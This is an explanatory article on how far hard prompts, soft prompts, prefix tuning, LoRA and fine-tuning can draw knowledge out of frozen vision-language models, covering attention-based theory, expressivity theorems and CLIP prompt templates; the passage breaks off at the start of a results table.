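# Prompting, fine-tuning and new data: what can be elicited from a frozen vision-language model

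## What is frozen in a vision-language model, and what can a prompt change?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a neural network that takes images and text as input. Without further qualification, "VLM" means the kind behind today's assistants, which answers in text. Its answers depend on the user's input and on its weights, the billions of numbers set by training. A new prompt changes only the input and leaves the model *frozen*, meaning that its weights stay the same. *Fine-tuning* trains the model further, which changes some or all of the weights. Prompts take little effort to try and are easy to undo, so it helps to know which failures they can fix, which need fine-tuning, and which need data that the model has never seen.

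A vision-language model might be shown a photograph of the front of a museum and asked, "How many galleries does this museum have?" The photograph doesn't show the galleries, so to answer correctly the model needs *visual knowledge*, the ability to tell this building apart from others by its appearance. It also needs *textual knowledge*, a fact about the museum that the language part of the model can state when given the museum's name. Finally, it needs a working connection between the two, so that the picture brings up the same fact as the name does. Whichever of these is missing, the user sees much the same result, either a wrong number or an evasive reply.

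In *Expanding the Boundaries of Vision Prior Knowledge in Multi-modal Large Language Models*, Liang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a real case similar to the invented museum question. They gave a VLM a photograph of the Portuguese Synagogue and asked where the synagogue's books went in 1979. The model answered incorrectly, but it got the answer right when they replaced the photograph with the words "This is Portuguese Synagogue", so it had the textual knowledge. The test doesn't show whether the model failed to recognise the building in the photograph, or recognised it but failed to retrieve the fact.

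### From photograph to answer

Most open VLMs have three parts. A *vision encoder* turns the image into vectors (lists of numbers). A *projector*, a small network, converts those vectors into inputs for a *language model*, which produces the text. *Visual Instruction Tuning* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced LLaVA, whose design is so simple that *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) treats it as the minimal template for such models.

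A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and it starts by looking up a vector for each token. In a model with 7 billion weights (or parameters), that vector typically holds 4,096 numbers, the model's *width*. The vision encoder's vectors have a different width and come from a different training run, so the language model cannot use them as they are. LLaVA's projector is a single matrix W that bridges the gap:

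H = W · Z

Here Z stands for the vectors from the vision encoder and H for vectors of the language model's width. The language model receives H and the question's token vectors as one sequence. It computes a probability for every token that could come next, emits one, appends it to the sequence and repeats. The probability of a whole answer x₁ … x_L is the product of these steps:

p(answer | image, question) = ∏ p(xᵢ | image, question, x₁ … xᵢ₋₁)

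For the museum, the right number gets a high probability only if the vectors at the image positions steer the calculation towards it.

*VectraYX-Vision-1B* (2026) describes a small VLM for cybersecurity images. Its vision encoder cuts a picture of 384 by 384 pixels into 27 × 27 = 729 patches and outputs 1,152 numbers for each. The projector turns these into 729 vectors of width 2,048, which the language model handles exactly like text tokens. *A failure of Imagination* (2026) describes the same arrangement in the Qwen 2.5 VL models. Their successor, Qwen3-VL, differs slightly in that features from three levels of the vision encoder also enter the first three layers of the language model directly, according to the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025).

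A part that is frozen in one experiment may have been trained extensively before it. Liu and colleagues first trained only the projector, on 595,000 image-caption pairs, and then trained the projector and language model together on 158,000 instruction examples, keeping the vision encoder frozen throughout. The Qwen team also began with the projector alone, on about 67 billion tokens, but then trained all three parts on roughly 2.1 trillion. VLMs can therefore differ in how much training signal, if any, their vision encoder has received from the language model.

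LLaVA's vision encoder comes from CLIP, which is a *dual-encoder model*. It has one network that turns an image into a vector and another that does the same for text, and it scores how well the two vectors match. CLIP can pick the museum's name from a list of candidates, but it doesn't generate text, so it can't state how many galleries there are.

Tsimpoukelli, Menick and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Few-Shot Learning with Frozen Language Models*, tested how much of this connection can form while the language model stays frozen. They used a 7-billion-parameter language model and trained only a vision encoder, which fed each image to the language model as two vectors. In one hand-picked sample, they showed the system an aeroplane and asked who invented it, and it answered the Wright brothers. The training captions had general words in place of proper names, so that fact must have come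 from the language model's earlier training on text. On OKVQA, a benchmark of questions that need outside knowledge, the system scored 5.9% with no worked examples in its input and 12.6% with four. A version trained on blacked-out images scored 3.3% without examples, so the connection was real but weak. Training the language model's weights on the captions as well lowered the score without examples to 4.2%. Tsimpoukelli and colleagues attributed this to the small amount of caption data compared with the text that the language model had learned from.

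### The interventions, from rewording to new data

Changing the *hard prompt*, the instruction or template in ordinary words, is the lightest intervention and requires no training. For the museum, one might write "First name the building, then say how many galleries it has."

A *soft prompt* consists of vectors that need not correspond to any words. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant (2021), in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning*, put a handful of such vectors in front of the input of a frozen language model and learned their values from labelled examples, a method they named *prompt tuning*. For each example, the model computes the probability of the right answer, and backpropagation computes how to change each number in the prompt to raise that probability. Only those numbers change during training. The finished prompt is the same for every input. On SuperGLUE, a set of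 eight English language tasks, prompt tuning scored lower than full fine-tuning in small models and matched it at 11 billion parameters.

The cost is the number of vectors times their width. For 10 vectors of width 4,096 and a language model of 7 billion parameters:

10 × 4,096 = 40,960 trained numbers

40,960 ÷ 7,000,000,000 ≈ 0.0006%

That is one trained number for about every 171,000 frozen ones.

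*Prefix tuning* adds learned vectors at every layer of the language model, not only at the input. It leaves all the weights unchanged but acts directly on the model's intermediate computations. Lester and colleagues put the number of added parameters at 0.1 to 1% of the total in the models they compared. The share is smaller for a short prefix on a large model.

Training the projector changes some of the VLM's weights. It alters how every image reaches the language model but leaves the vision encoder and the language model unchanged. If the encoder separates the museum from other buildings and the language model has the number, the VLM might need only a better projector.

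Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) modifies the large networks themselves, as *A Survey on Efficient Vision-Language Models* (Shinde, Ravi and colleagues, 2025) explains. Fine-tuning replaces an m × n weight matrix W with W + ΔW. LoRA restricts the change to ΔW = ABᵀ, where A is m × r and B is n × r, so training adjusts r(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and r = 8, that is 65,536 numbers instead of 16.8 million. W stays fixed during training, but LoRA counts as fine-tuning because the resulting model uses W + ABᵀ to answer questions.

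Full fine-tuning trains every weight of the language model and usually the projector. Despite the name, many recipes, including LLaVA's, leave the vision encoder frozen. Such training can improve how the model uses image vectors, but the encoder still produces the same vectors for a given image.

New pretraining data changes what a model can learn. The Qwen team collected many images of named entities in more than a dozen categories, including landmarks, and rewrote sparse captions to identify the main subject. They sampled prominent entities more heavily than obscure ones, so a famous museum would be well represented while a provincial one might still be missing.

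The counts below assume a language model with 7 billion parameters and 32 layers of width 4,096, except for the projector's size, which comes from a smaller model.

| Intervention | What stays frozen | Numbers trained |
|---|---|---|
| Rewording | All weights | 0 |
| Soft prompt, 10 vectors | All weights | 40,960 |
| Prefix tuning, 10 vectors per layer | All weights | 10 × 4,096 × 32 ≈ 1.3 million |
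| Projector training | Vision encoder and language model | About 13 million in *VectraYX-Vision-1B* |
| LoRA, r = 8, two matrices per layer | The original weights | 65,536 × 2 × 32 ≈ 4.2 million |
| Full fine-tuning | Often the vision encoder | 7 billion or more |
| New pretraining data | Usually nothing in the main stages | 7 billion or more |

The interventions are ordered by the part of the system they change, so the number of trained parameters does not rise steadily from one to the next. For example, LoRA can train fewer parameters than projector training does and still change parts of the language model that projector training does not.

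In the LLaVA design, a prompt enters at the language model's input, after the vision encoder and the projector have produced their vectors. The prompt cannot change those vectors, but it can change the processing that follows. In every layer of the language model, each position in the sequence draws on the positions before it through a mechanism called attention. Soft-prompt vectors placed before the image therefore affect how the language model processes the image vectors, while those placed after it affect only the question and the answer. The attention weights stay frozen in both cases, which mathematically limits what added vectors can do. If the image vectors contain no information that distinguishes this museum from similar buildings, better wording will not identify it. A user could type the museum's name into the prompt, but then the user would be supplying the visual knowledge.

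To learn a soft prompt, an experimenter must be able to insert arbitrary vectors at the model's input and compute gradients through the model. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, pointed out that someone who reaches a model only through a vendor's interface can use only prompts written in words. Outside users of closed models normally have only this kind of access, so experiments with soft prompts mostly use open models.

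### Elicitation, teaching and what a prompt brings with it

To find out where the museum's identity gets lost, researchers use a *probe*, a simple test of whether information can be recovered from a model's internal vectors. One kind of probe is a small classifier, trained to name museums from the vision encoder's vectors for many photographs and then tested on photographs it has not seen. Another kind needs no training and measures the similarity between vectors. Liang and colleagues compared an encoder's vector for the synagogue photograph with text vectors for a long list of candidate names, and the correct name ranked 516th. They interpreted this as weak visual knowledge. The same comparison works on the projector's output or on any layer of the language model. A successful probe shows that the information is recoverable at that point, but not that the model uses it.

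A *latent capability* is one that a trained model already has the means for but does not show under ordinary prompts. *Elicitation* makes a model show such a capability, while *teaching* gives it knowledge or skill that it lacked. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for the fine-tuning of language models. It notes that the difference is hard to see in practice because models with and without a latent capability can start from identical scores and both improve with training.

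The amount of training behind a gain can suggest whether the ability was elicited or taught. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters recovered up to half of the gap between an untouched language model and a fully fine-tuned one. Training thousands to tens of thousands of parameters recovered 95% of it. *Bits That Count* finds that elicitation takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching a model to comparable performance. On that evidence, a large gain from training 40,960 numbers looks like elicitation.

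A soft prompt's success does not prove that the frozen model already had the knowledge, because the prompt is learned from labelled examples and can carry some of their content. Lester and colleagues found that the words closest to their learned vectors often included the names of the answer classes. To test for the effect directly, Zhong and colleagues learned soft prompts that made BERT, an early language model, fill in facts such as a person's place of birth. Accuracy rose from 31.1% with handwritten prompts to 48.6%, although the training and test facts did not overlap. They then learned prompts for a copy of BERT with random weights, which contained no facts, and it still got some answers right. Mostly, the prompt had made the network output whichever answer was most common in the training examples.

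Zhong and colleagues also divided the test facts by whether simple models with no pretrained knowledge could predict them from the training examples. The soft prompt raised accuracy from 41.5% to 75.6% on the predictable facts and from 24.3% to 33.0% on the rest. The smaller gain is better evidence of elicitation, though they caution that subtler patterns in the training data might explain part of it too. *Give Me the Facts!* (2023), a survey of work on factual knowledge in language models, leaves open whether optimised prompts do better because they leak new knowledge into the model.

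The small size of a soft prompt does not rule this out either. In *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025) trained a single input vector for each text so that a frozen language model would reproduce it. With Llama-3.1-8B, one vector was enough for up to 1,568 tokens of ordinary prose. The model's existing knowledge of English accounts for part of that capacity. That knowledge helps little with random words, but one vector could still reproduce up to 792 tokens of them, which is enough for a few hundred gallery counts. However, each vector had to reproduce only one text, whereas a prompt for museum questions would also have to link every number to the right building, which is harder to learn.

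Suppose someone trains a soft prompt on a thousand museum photographs labelled with gallery counts, and accuracy goes up. Part of the gain may come from the format, since the prompt now leads the model to reply with a bare number. Part may come from guessing a typical gallery count, and if the same museums appear in the test, part may come from answers stored in the prompt. Only the gain that remains after subtracting the guesses and the stored answers can count as evidence that the frozen model already had the knowledge.

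## What can a learned prompt do in principle?

A prompt influences a frozen language model through attention. Each layer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Much of the theory of prompting builds on a short derivation of how extra vectors can change a single head's output.

### One attention head

Take the last token of the question "How many galleries does this museum have?" A head multiplies the vector at this position by a frozen matrix to get a *query* q. With two other frozen matrices, it computes a *key* kⱼ and a *value* vⱼ from the vector at each position j. The match between query and key determines the weight wⱼ of each position, and the head's output is the weighted average of the values:

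wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ) / Σᵣ exp(q · kᵣ)

output = Σⱼ wⱼ vⱼ

These formulas omit a constant that scales q · kⱼ. Dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1, an operation called softmax.

Now put a prefix, a few learned vectors, at the front of the sequence. In the first layer, the image and question vectors are the same as before and so are the matrices, so exp(q · kⱼ) stays the same for every original position. Only the sum in the denominator grows. Let C be the part of it that comes from the original positions and P the part that comes from the prefix. The prefix then takes the share a = P / (C + P) of the attention, and

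new wⱼ = exp(q · kⱼ) / (C + P) = (1 − a) × old wⱼ

new output = (1 − a) × old output + a × (weighted average of the prefix's values)

Suppose the sequence contains two image tokens whose exponentiated attention scores are 4 and 1, which gives them weights of 0.8 and 0.2. A prefix whose exponentiated scores sum to 5 takes half of the attention. The image tokens' weights fall to 4/10 = 0.4 and 1/10 = 0.1, so the first still has four times the weight of the second. If the second token shows the one detail that identifies the museum, no prefix can make this head give it more weight than the first. Fine-tuning can, because it changes the matrices that produce the queries and keys.

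Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023) used this derivation in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* to argue that a prefix can only bias a head's output. With one prefix vector, the bias always points in the same direction, and the photograph affects only its strength. A prefix of n vectors can push the output in up to n independent directions, but trained prefixes seem to use few of them. In the trained prefixes the researchers examined, attention was spread over the prefix positions in nearly the same way for every input. The same equations apply to a hard prompt, since words also reach the first layer as vectors.

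### Across several layers

The ratio between the image tokens is fixed only in a layer whose inputs the prefix has not yet altered. The second layer receives the first layer's outputs, which the prefix has already shifted. Petrov and colleagues worked out the effect for two attention layers with nothing between them and one prefix vector in the first. Let m be the prefix's value, tⱼ the first layer's original output at position j, and B(x, y) the second layer's score for a query from x and a key from y. If the prefix takes the same share a at every position, the new score between positions i and j is

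(1 − a)² B(tᵢ, tⱼ) + a(1 − a) B(m, tⱼ) + terms that are the same for every j

The last terms cancel in the softmax. Suppose that a is ½ and that the second layer originally gave the two image tokens weights of 0.8 and 0.2, so their scores differed by ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The first term reduces this difference to a quarter of its value, or 0.35. If B(m, tⱼ) is 6 higher for the second image token, the middle term raises that token's score by 1.5 relative to the first. The prefix has then reversed the order, with the second token ahead by 1.15 and the weights now 0.24 and 0.76.

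In this simplified case, the new term B(m, tⱼ) depends on the image token but not on the token that attends to it. The prefix can therefore make one image token more prominent for all later positions, but it cannot create a new matching rule, such as one that links questions about roofs to patches of roof and questions about doors to patches of door. Fine-tuning the query and key matrices can create such a rule. In real transformers, each attention step is followed by a small network called an MLP, which processes every position separately and makes more complicated effects possible. For these models, Petrov and colleagues relied largely on experiments.

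A small transformer with one layer and one head learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Full fine-tuning then taught it to sort in descending order with 85% accuracy. Training a one-vector prefix for the same task left accuracy at 0%, because the model still attended to the smallest digits first. Another one-layer model, with four heads, was trained on equal proportions of four tasks: sorting up, sorting down, adding one and adding two. Nothing in its input indicated which task applied, so it scored about 25% on each. Training a prefix for any one task raised accuracy on that task to between 90% and 98%.

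A 40-layer model trained on the same four tasks could also combine them. With a ten-vector prefix, it sorted the digits and added one to each with 93% accuracy, although it had never seen the two steps together. With another prefix, it was only 1% accurate at replacing each digit with the number of times it occurs in the sequence. That task requires finding and counting equal digits, which none of the four tasks had required. A lack of trained parameters cannot explain this failure, because in a four-layer model, LoRA reached 92% on the counting task while a 12-vector prefix with the same number of trained parameters scored 0%.

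Petrov and colleagues left open how far these results extend to large pretrained models. In their original abstract, they called prefix tuning "strictly less expressive" than full fine-tuning. In the revised abstract of April 2024, they changed this to "potentially less expressive" and added that such methods "may not be able to" learn tasks that need new attention patterns.

### A dispute about why prefixes underperform

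Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PrefixMemory-Tuning*, argue that rigid attention patterns do not explain why prefix tuning does badly on modern language models. They trained prefixes for LLaMA2-7B-Chat and Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, then removed the prefix's share of the last layer's attention weights and rescaled the rest to add up to 1. The resulting pattern among the real tokens differed markedly from the original model's. They used only one example from each of two datasets, so the result shows that the pattern can change, but not how much it usually does.

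Wang, Chen and colleagues also compared the outputs of Qwen's 18th layer with and without a prefix, using a similarity measure that equals 1 when nothing has changed. The similarity fell to 0.88 with 16 prefix vectors, 0.82 with 32 and 0.80 with 64, compared with 0.998 for LoRA. They treat these figures as an approximation of changes in attention. However, a layer's outputs also shift when the prefix adds its own values, and the figures do not separate this effect from changes in attention.

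Both measurements come from deep layers, so they are compatible with the one-layer derivation. The cause of the poor results is disputed. Wang, Chen and colleagues attribute them to the trade-off between a and 1 − a: a prefix that is long relative to the input leaves the input with little influence, and a long input does the same to the prefix. They moved the learned part outside the softmax, so that it adds to the head's output without reducing the input's share. Trained on a few examples per class, this version scored on average 29.4 percentage points higher than prefix tuning and 8.1 points higher than LoRA. But it also replaces the prefix vectors with a more flexible trainable matrix, so the gain does not show that the trade-off was the main problem.

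The trade-off could matter in VLMs because images take up many positions. If ten prompt vectors and 729 image vectors all match the query equally well, the prompt gets 10/739 of the attention, or 1.4%, and the question's tokens reduce that share further. For the prompt to get half, each prompt vector's score must exceed the image vectors' scores by ln 72.9 ≈ 4.3. Training can raise the scores by making the prompt vectors larger. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (Wang, Chauhan and colleagues, 2023) reports such growth in soft prompts tuned for the language model LLaMA 7B, where the prompt vectors kept getting larger until the training loss levelled off.

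### When a prompt can produce any function

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues also proved that prompts are universal for a suitably built transformer. For any error tolerance and any limit on how fast a function's output can change with its input, there is a transformer with fixed weights that can approximate every function within that limit, given the right soft prompt for each. The functions take a sequence of vectors and return another of the same length.

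The proof constructs a transformer that works by lookup. It rounds inputs and outputs to a grid, which leaves a finite number of possible functions, and gives each function its own prompt. The prompt specifies the whole function, and the weights only carry it out. For example, if the input and output each consist of two numbers with ten grid values per number, there are 100 possible inputs and 100 possible outputs, so there are 100¹⁰⁰ = 10²⁰⁰ functions. A prompt made of the same ten grid values needs at least 200 numbers to distinguish them all. There is no particular reason to expect ordinary pretraining to produce such weights.

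Later theorems rely less on a transformer built for the purpose. The survey *On the Universality of Transformer Architectures; How Much Attention Is Enough?* (2025) reports that prefix tuning can be universal with a single attention head if the number of layers grows in proportion to sequence length. *A Theoretical Framework for Prompt Engineering* (2025) shows that a constructed transformer needs a much shorter prompt if its first layer uses a special activation function.

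Hsu and Lai (2026), in *Training-Free Universal Approximation by Prompting Random Transformers*, go further and use one attention layer with random, untrained weights. They choose prompt vectors for which attention imitates the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, a classical method that predicts the value at a point x from stored examples (xⱼ, yⱼ):

prediction = Σⱼ exp(−|x − xⱼ|² / 2h²) yⱼ / Σⱼ exp(−|x − xⱼ|² / 2h²)

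The number h sets how quickly an example's influence fades with distance. The formula has the same form as an attention head's output, with the stored points as keys and the stored answers as values. With enough prompt vectors, the random layer can approximate any function that meets a mild smoothness condition. Hsu and Lai also show that the prompt's length, the size of its vectors and the network's width trade off against one another. For the museum, the prompt would store example buildings with their gallery counts, and the answer would depend on how similar the new building is to each of them. The frozen network would contribute no learned knowledge, because its weights would be random.

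### A dataset that no prompt can fit

The impossibility theorem of Wang, Chauhan and colleagues concerns a dataset of two examples, each two tokens long. Both examples end in the same token, x₀, but start with different ones. In a VLM, x₀ could be the question mark at the end of the museum question, with a different photograph before it in each example.

Let o₁ and o₂ be the attention output at x₀ in the two examples without a prompt. Let u₁ and u₂ be the attention outputs that the MLP would need in order to give the two correct answers. In a one-layer model, the weighted average p of the prompt's values is the same in both examples, because the prompt and the query from x₀ are the same. A prompt that fits both examples must therefore satisfy

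u₁ = (1 − a₁) o₁ + a₁ p

u₂ = (1 − a₂) o₂ + a₂ p

Wang, Chauhan and colleagues choose the examples so that o₁ is perpendicular to o₂, u₁ and u₂. Taking the dot product of the second equation with o₁ gives 0 = a₂ (p · o₁), so p is also perpendicular to o₁. Taking the dot product of the first equation with o₁ then gives 0 = (1 − a₁) |o₁|². This is impossible, because o₁ is not zero and softmax never gives the prompt all of the attention. The argument does not depend on the prompt's length, so adding prompt vectors does not help.

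The theorem rests on these assumptions:

- The transformer has a single layer, with softmax attention followed by an MLP and no layer normalisation. The proof covers one head, and Wang, Chauhan and colleagues state that it extends to several.
- The query, key and value matrices have full rank, which means that they do not collapse any direction of their input.
- The MLP can produce every target output, and the two examples still differ after the attention step.
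- The vectors have enough dimensions for the perpendicular choices. Four are enough if the MLP is invertible, meaning that it never maps two inputs to the same output.
- The prompt must reproduce the target outputs exactly.

Under the same conditions, fine-tuning the MLP can fit both examples, because it receives a different vector for each. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues checked this with three such datasets in ten dimensions. Beyond a certain prompt length, adding more prompt vectors no longer reduced the error, while fine-tuning or LoRA on the MLP brought it almost to zero.

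Whether a similar dataset exists for deep transformers is an open question. After the first layer, the vector at x₀ contains information from the token before it. The queries in the next layer therefore differ between the examples, and the prompt's contribution p can differ too, so the argument no longer holds. A VLM also only has to give the right word the highest score, not reproduce an exact vector. Wang, Chauhan and colleagues prove a weaker result for networks with several layers. If every attention block and every MLP brings its inputs closer together, the whole network is invertible, so no prompt can make two inputs produce exactly the same output. This guarantee fails once the prompt vectors are large enough. Even when it holds, two photographs can lead to the same word through different final vectors.

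Other theorems limit how much a prompt can store. For a one-layer transformer, Wang, Chauhan and colleagues construct datasets of n examples that need at least n prompt vectors, if n is smaller than the model's width. In the worst case, then, storing facts about 1,000 unrelated museums takes 1,000 vectors. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) proves that the number of items a transformer can memorise through a prompt grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length, and that the total amount of new information is capped however long the prompt is. The cap need not be low in practice, since Kuratov and colleagues made a model reproduce more than a thousand tokens of prose from one vector.

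### Prompts as evidence about the task

Genewein, Ruoss and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning*, start from pretraining instead of attention. Suppose a model learns to predict sequences from many tasks without any label that identifies the task. The best it can do on average is to act as a Bayesian predictor, which weighs the tasks by how well they explain the context so far:

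P(next token | context) = Σ over tasks τ of P(next token | context, τ) × P(τ | context)

A prompt adds context, which changes the weights P(τ | context), but pretraining has already fixed the set of tasks and each task's predictions. Genewein and colleagues show that if the target is a single task from pretraining, a long enough prompt can make the predictions nearly optimal. They also show that this can fail if the target requires behaviour unlike that of any pretraining task or is a mixture of tasks.

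They illustrate this with coin flips. In pretraining, each sequence comes from a coin whose probability of heads, θ, can be anything from 0 to 1 with equal likelihood. After h heads and t tails, the plausibility of each θ is proportional to θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ, and the best prediction for the next flip is

P(heads) = (h + 1) / (h + t + 2)

Suppose the target is a single coin with θ = 0.2. After a prompt of 20 heads and 80 tails, the predicted probability of heads on the first flip is 21/102 ≈ 0.21. Longer prompts with the same proportion of heads bring the prediction arbitrarily close to 0.2.

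Now suppose that the target is a mixture, in which each sequence comes from a coin with θ = 0.2 or a coin with θ = 0.8, with equal probability. The ideal predictor starts at 0.5 and quickly works out which of the two coins it is seeing. It needs a belief with two peaks, at 0.2 and 0.8, and nothing in between. But θʰ(1 − θ)ᵗ never has more than one peak, whatever flips the prompt contains. A balanced prompt of three heads and three tails makes matters worse, since it is evidence for a fair coin:

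| Flips seen after the prompt | Ideal predictor for the two coins | Pretrained predictor, no prompt | Pretrained predictor, balanced prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 head | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.56 |
| 3 heads | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| 8 heads, 2 tails | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.67 |

An unbalanced prompt would suit one of the coins and mislead the predictor about the other.

Genewein and colleagues tested these predictions on small transformers and on LSTMs, an older kind of sequence network. A soft prompt of six vectors made both networks optimal for the single coin. The researchers also tried every sequence of six ordinary flips, and none did so. For the mixture of two coins, soft prompts improved the networks' predictions but did not make them optimal, even when lengthened to 25 vectors. Full fine-tuning and LoRA both reached the optimum in the transformer.

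The result depends on what the pretraining data contained. If pretraining had used only two coins, with θ = 1/3 and θ = 2/3, a balanced prompt would have left both equally plausible, and the predictor would have remained a mixture. Genewein and colleagues also show that an ideal predictor trained on all computable patterns could in theory be steered to any of them, though perhaps only with very long prompts. Nobody can list the pretraining tasks of a large model, so it is hard to tell in advance whether a target is new.

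### Why soft prompts can do more than words

A hard prompt can use only the vectors of tokens in the vocabulary, whereas a soft prompt can use any vector in the same space. With a vocabulary of three tokens, a one-token hard prompt can select at most three behaviours, but there are 3³ = 27 ways to assign one of three answers to each of three possible inputs. Petrov and colleagues constructed a transformer in which a single soft vector can select any of the 27, because its entries encode the answer for each input. In the pretrained model LLaMA-7B, they found that using each of the 32,000 tokens alone as a prompt produced 24,426 different continuations, while varying one soft vector produced at least 46,812 different ten-token sequences.

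Soft prompts can also put a network into states that no ordinary text produces. The Bayesian theory does not formally cover such inputs, which may be why six soft vectors worked for the single coin when six flips did not. Genewein and colleagues also applied soft prompts to an untrained transformer. It came close to the ideal predictor for the two coins, but its performance fell rapidly on sequences longer than those used for tuning. This is further evidence that a soft prompt can succeed without any knowledge from pretraining.

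Prefix tuning has even more freedom, because it supplies new vectors at every layer. *Prefix-Tuning* (2021), which introduced the method, reported that performance dropped significantly when only the input vectors were trainable. Performance improved with prefix length up to 200 vectors for summarising text and 10 for describing tables, then declined slightly.

These extra freedoms do not change the frozen weights, including those of the output layer. In a model of width 4,096 with a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, that layer computes 32,000 scores from 4,096 numbers, so most combinations of scores are out of reach for any prompt. *Distribution Prompting* (Wang, Zhu and Shi, 2025) measured how closely prompts could make four language models match chosen next-token probabilities. Soft prompts generally came closer than hard prompts. Both did well when the target put nearly all the probability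 on one token or spread it almost evenly, but targets in between were difficult even for soft prompts. Probabilities produced by a language model were easier to match than random ones.

### What a prompt in words cannot guarantee

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, study the kind of prompt that most users write. They prove that finding the best hard prompt for a given transformer and task is NP-hard if the prompt's length may grow only polynomially with the length of the answers, even when the task has a single question. No efficient method can therefore solve every such problem unless P = NP. The proof uses specially constructed transformers, so it does not show that good prompts are hard to find for a typical model. But it does mean that a failed search is weak evidence that no good prompt exists.

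Yu and colleagues also prove that hard prompts of polynomial length are incomplete. For some sets of questions, no fixed transformer can give every possible set of answers to a chosen accuracy, whatever prompt of that length it receives. The theorem requires that answers can be arbitrarily long. If answer length is limited, a transformer designed for those particular questions can usually produce any set of answers, given the right prompt.

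Two further theorems show that a prompt can be too short or too long. A prompt much shorter than the answer has almost no effect on the average loss per token, because its influence fades as the answer grows. If the prompt is much longer than the question and answer, the model tends to give the same answer to all questions of the same length that end in the same token. The attention formula suggests why. If every token receives equal attention, a 20-token question after a 20,000-token prompt gets only 0.1% of the total. Prompts whose length is proportional to that of the answer can avoid both problems, though Yu and colleagues prove this only for certain transformers.

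These length results have little bearing on a question like the museum's. The answer is a single number, so even a short prompt is longer than the answer. The theorem about long prompts also assumes that the answer is longer than the question, but here the question includes an image, which alone can occupy hundreds of positions.

More relevant is the bound on how well a prompt generalises. Suppose someone picks a prompt of at most L tokens because it does well on N examples. With probability 1 − δ, its success rate on new examples from the same source differs from the rate on those N examples by at most

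(√(8L ln(T + 1)) + √(½ ln(1/δ))) / √N

where T is the size of the vocabulary. For a 20-token prompt and a vocabulary of 32,000, guaranteeing a gap of at most 10 percentage points with 95% confidence takes about 176,000 examples. Most prompts probably generalise from far fewer, since the formula covers the worst case. But Yu and colleagues show that a prompt whose length is comparable to the number of examples can fit them all and still fail on almost everything else.

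### What to expect from vision-language models

The experiments above used text or synthetic sequences, but the attention derivation applies equally to LLaVA-type VLMs. Prompts should work best when they select something the model already does. A VLM that has learned both to describe and to name buildings might describe them by default, and a prompt could switch it to naming, much as the prefixes of Petrov and colleagues selected one of four number tasks. Combining two familiar steps also looks feasible. If a model can name the museum from the photograph and can state the number of galleries when given the name, a prompt that makes it do one after the other has a good chance of working.

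A learned prompt is less likely to work when the answer requires the model to relate parts of the image in a way it has never learned, such as matching and counting repeated objects. It is also less likely to work when the model lacks the necessary facts, because the prompt itself would have to store them. Fine-tuning is a better fit in both cases, provided that the image vectors contain the necessary information.

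The theory is less restrictive when the prompt comes after the image, as a typed question usually does. The prompt vectors then attend to the image in the first layer, so their values depend on the image from the second layer on, and they no longer add a fixed set of vectors to a head's output. Petrov and colleagues therefore caution that their results do not necessarily apply to hard or soft prompts placed after the input.

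Petrov and colleagues suggest that if prefix tuning fails on a task, the model probably lacks a skill the task requires. That inference is risky, because training may have failed to find a good prefix, or the prefix may have received too little attention among hundreds of image vectors. If LoRA succeeds with the same number of trained parameters, too few parameters can't explain the failure, but LoRA may have either added the skill or brought out one the model already had.

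Theory cannot determine which attention patterns a particular VLM has learned, or whether training will find a prompt that uses them. Experiments are needed to measure how much soft prompts improve VLMs in practice, and how much of the improvement extends to subjects absent from the prompt's training examples.

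## When does a prompt bring out recognition that CLIP already had?

CLIP, which supplies LLaVA's vision encoder, is a simpler test case than a VLM that writes its answers. It only scores how well an image matches each of several texts, so changing the wording can affect only the text vectors.

### How CLIP classifies a photograph

CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs. Training raised the cosine similarity between each image's vector and the vector of its text, and lowered it for mismatched pairs. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so it is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are perpendicular.

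This training makes *zero-shot* classification possible, meaning classification without any labelled examples of the task:

1. The image encoder turns the photograph into a vector f.
2. The user puts each candidate class name into a template such as "a photo of a [class]", and the text encoder turns each sentence into a vector wᵢ.
3. CLIP computes cos(wᵢ, f) for every class and picks the class with the highest value.

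A softmax converts the similarities into probabilities:

p(class i | image) = exp(cos(wᵢ, f) / τ) / Σⱼ exp(cos(wⱼ, f) / τ)

CLIP learned the temperature τ in training. Suppose τ is 0.01, and a photograph of the museum has a similarity of 0.27 with "museum", 0.25 with "library" and 0.20 with "railway station". Dividing by τ gives 27, 25 and 20, and the resulting probabilities are 88%, 12% and 0.1%. If different wording raised the similarity with "library" to 0.28 and left the others unchanged, CLIP would choose "library".

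Small shifts in the text vectors can thus change the answer while f stays the same. But wording can't add a distinction that the image vectors lack. So when a better handwritten prompt makes CLIP classify many more photographs correctly, the image vectors must already have contained the difference between the classes.

### Templates and class names

Early experiments showed that CLIP was very sensitive to its prompt template. In *Learning to Prompt for Vision-Language Models*, Zhou, Yang and colleagues (2021) reported that adding "a" before the class name raised accuracy by more than 5 percentage points on Caltech101, a dataset of everyday objects. Words that described the task also helped, such as "flower" for flower species, "texture" for surface textures and "satellite" for satellite images.

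Wording still matters in newer dual-encoder models. In *Image Recognition with Vision and Language Embeddings of VLMs*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2025) tested SigLIP 2 on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. They varied the prompt template and compared ImageNet's original class names with a revised, less ambiguous list.

| Text for each class | SigLIP 2 accuracy |
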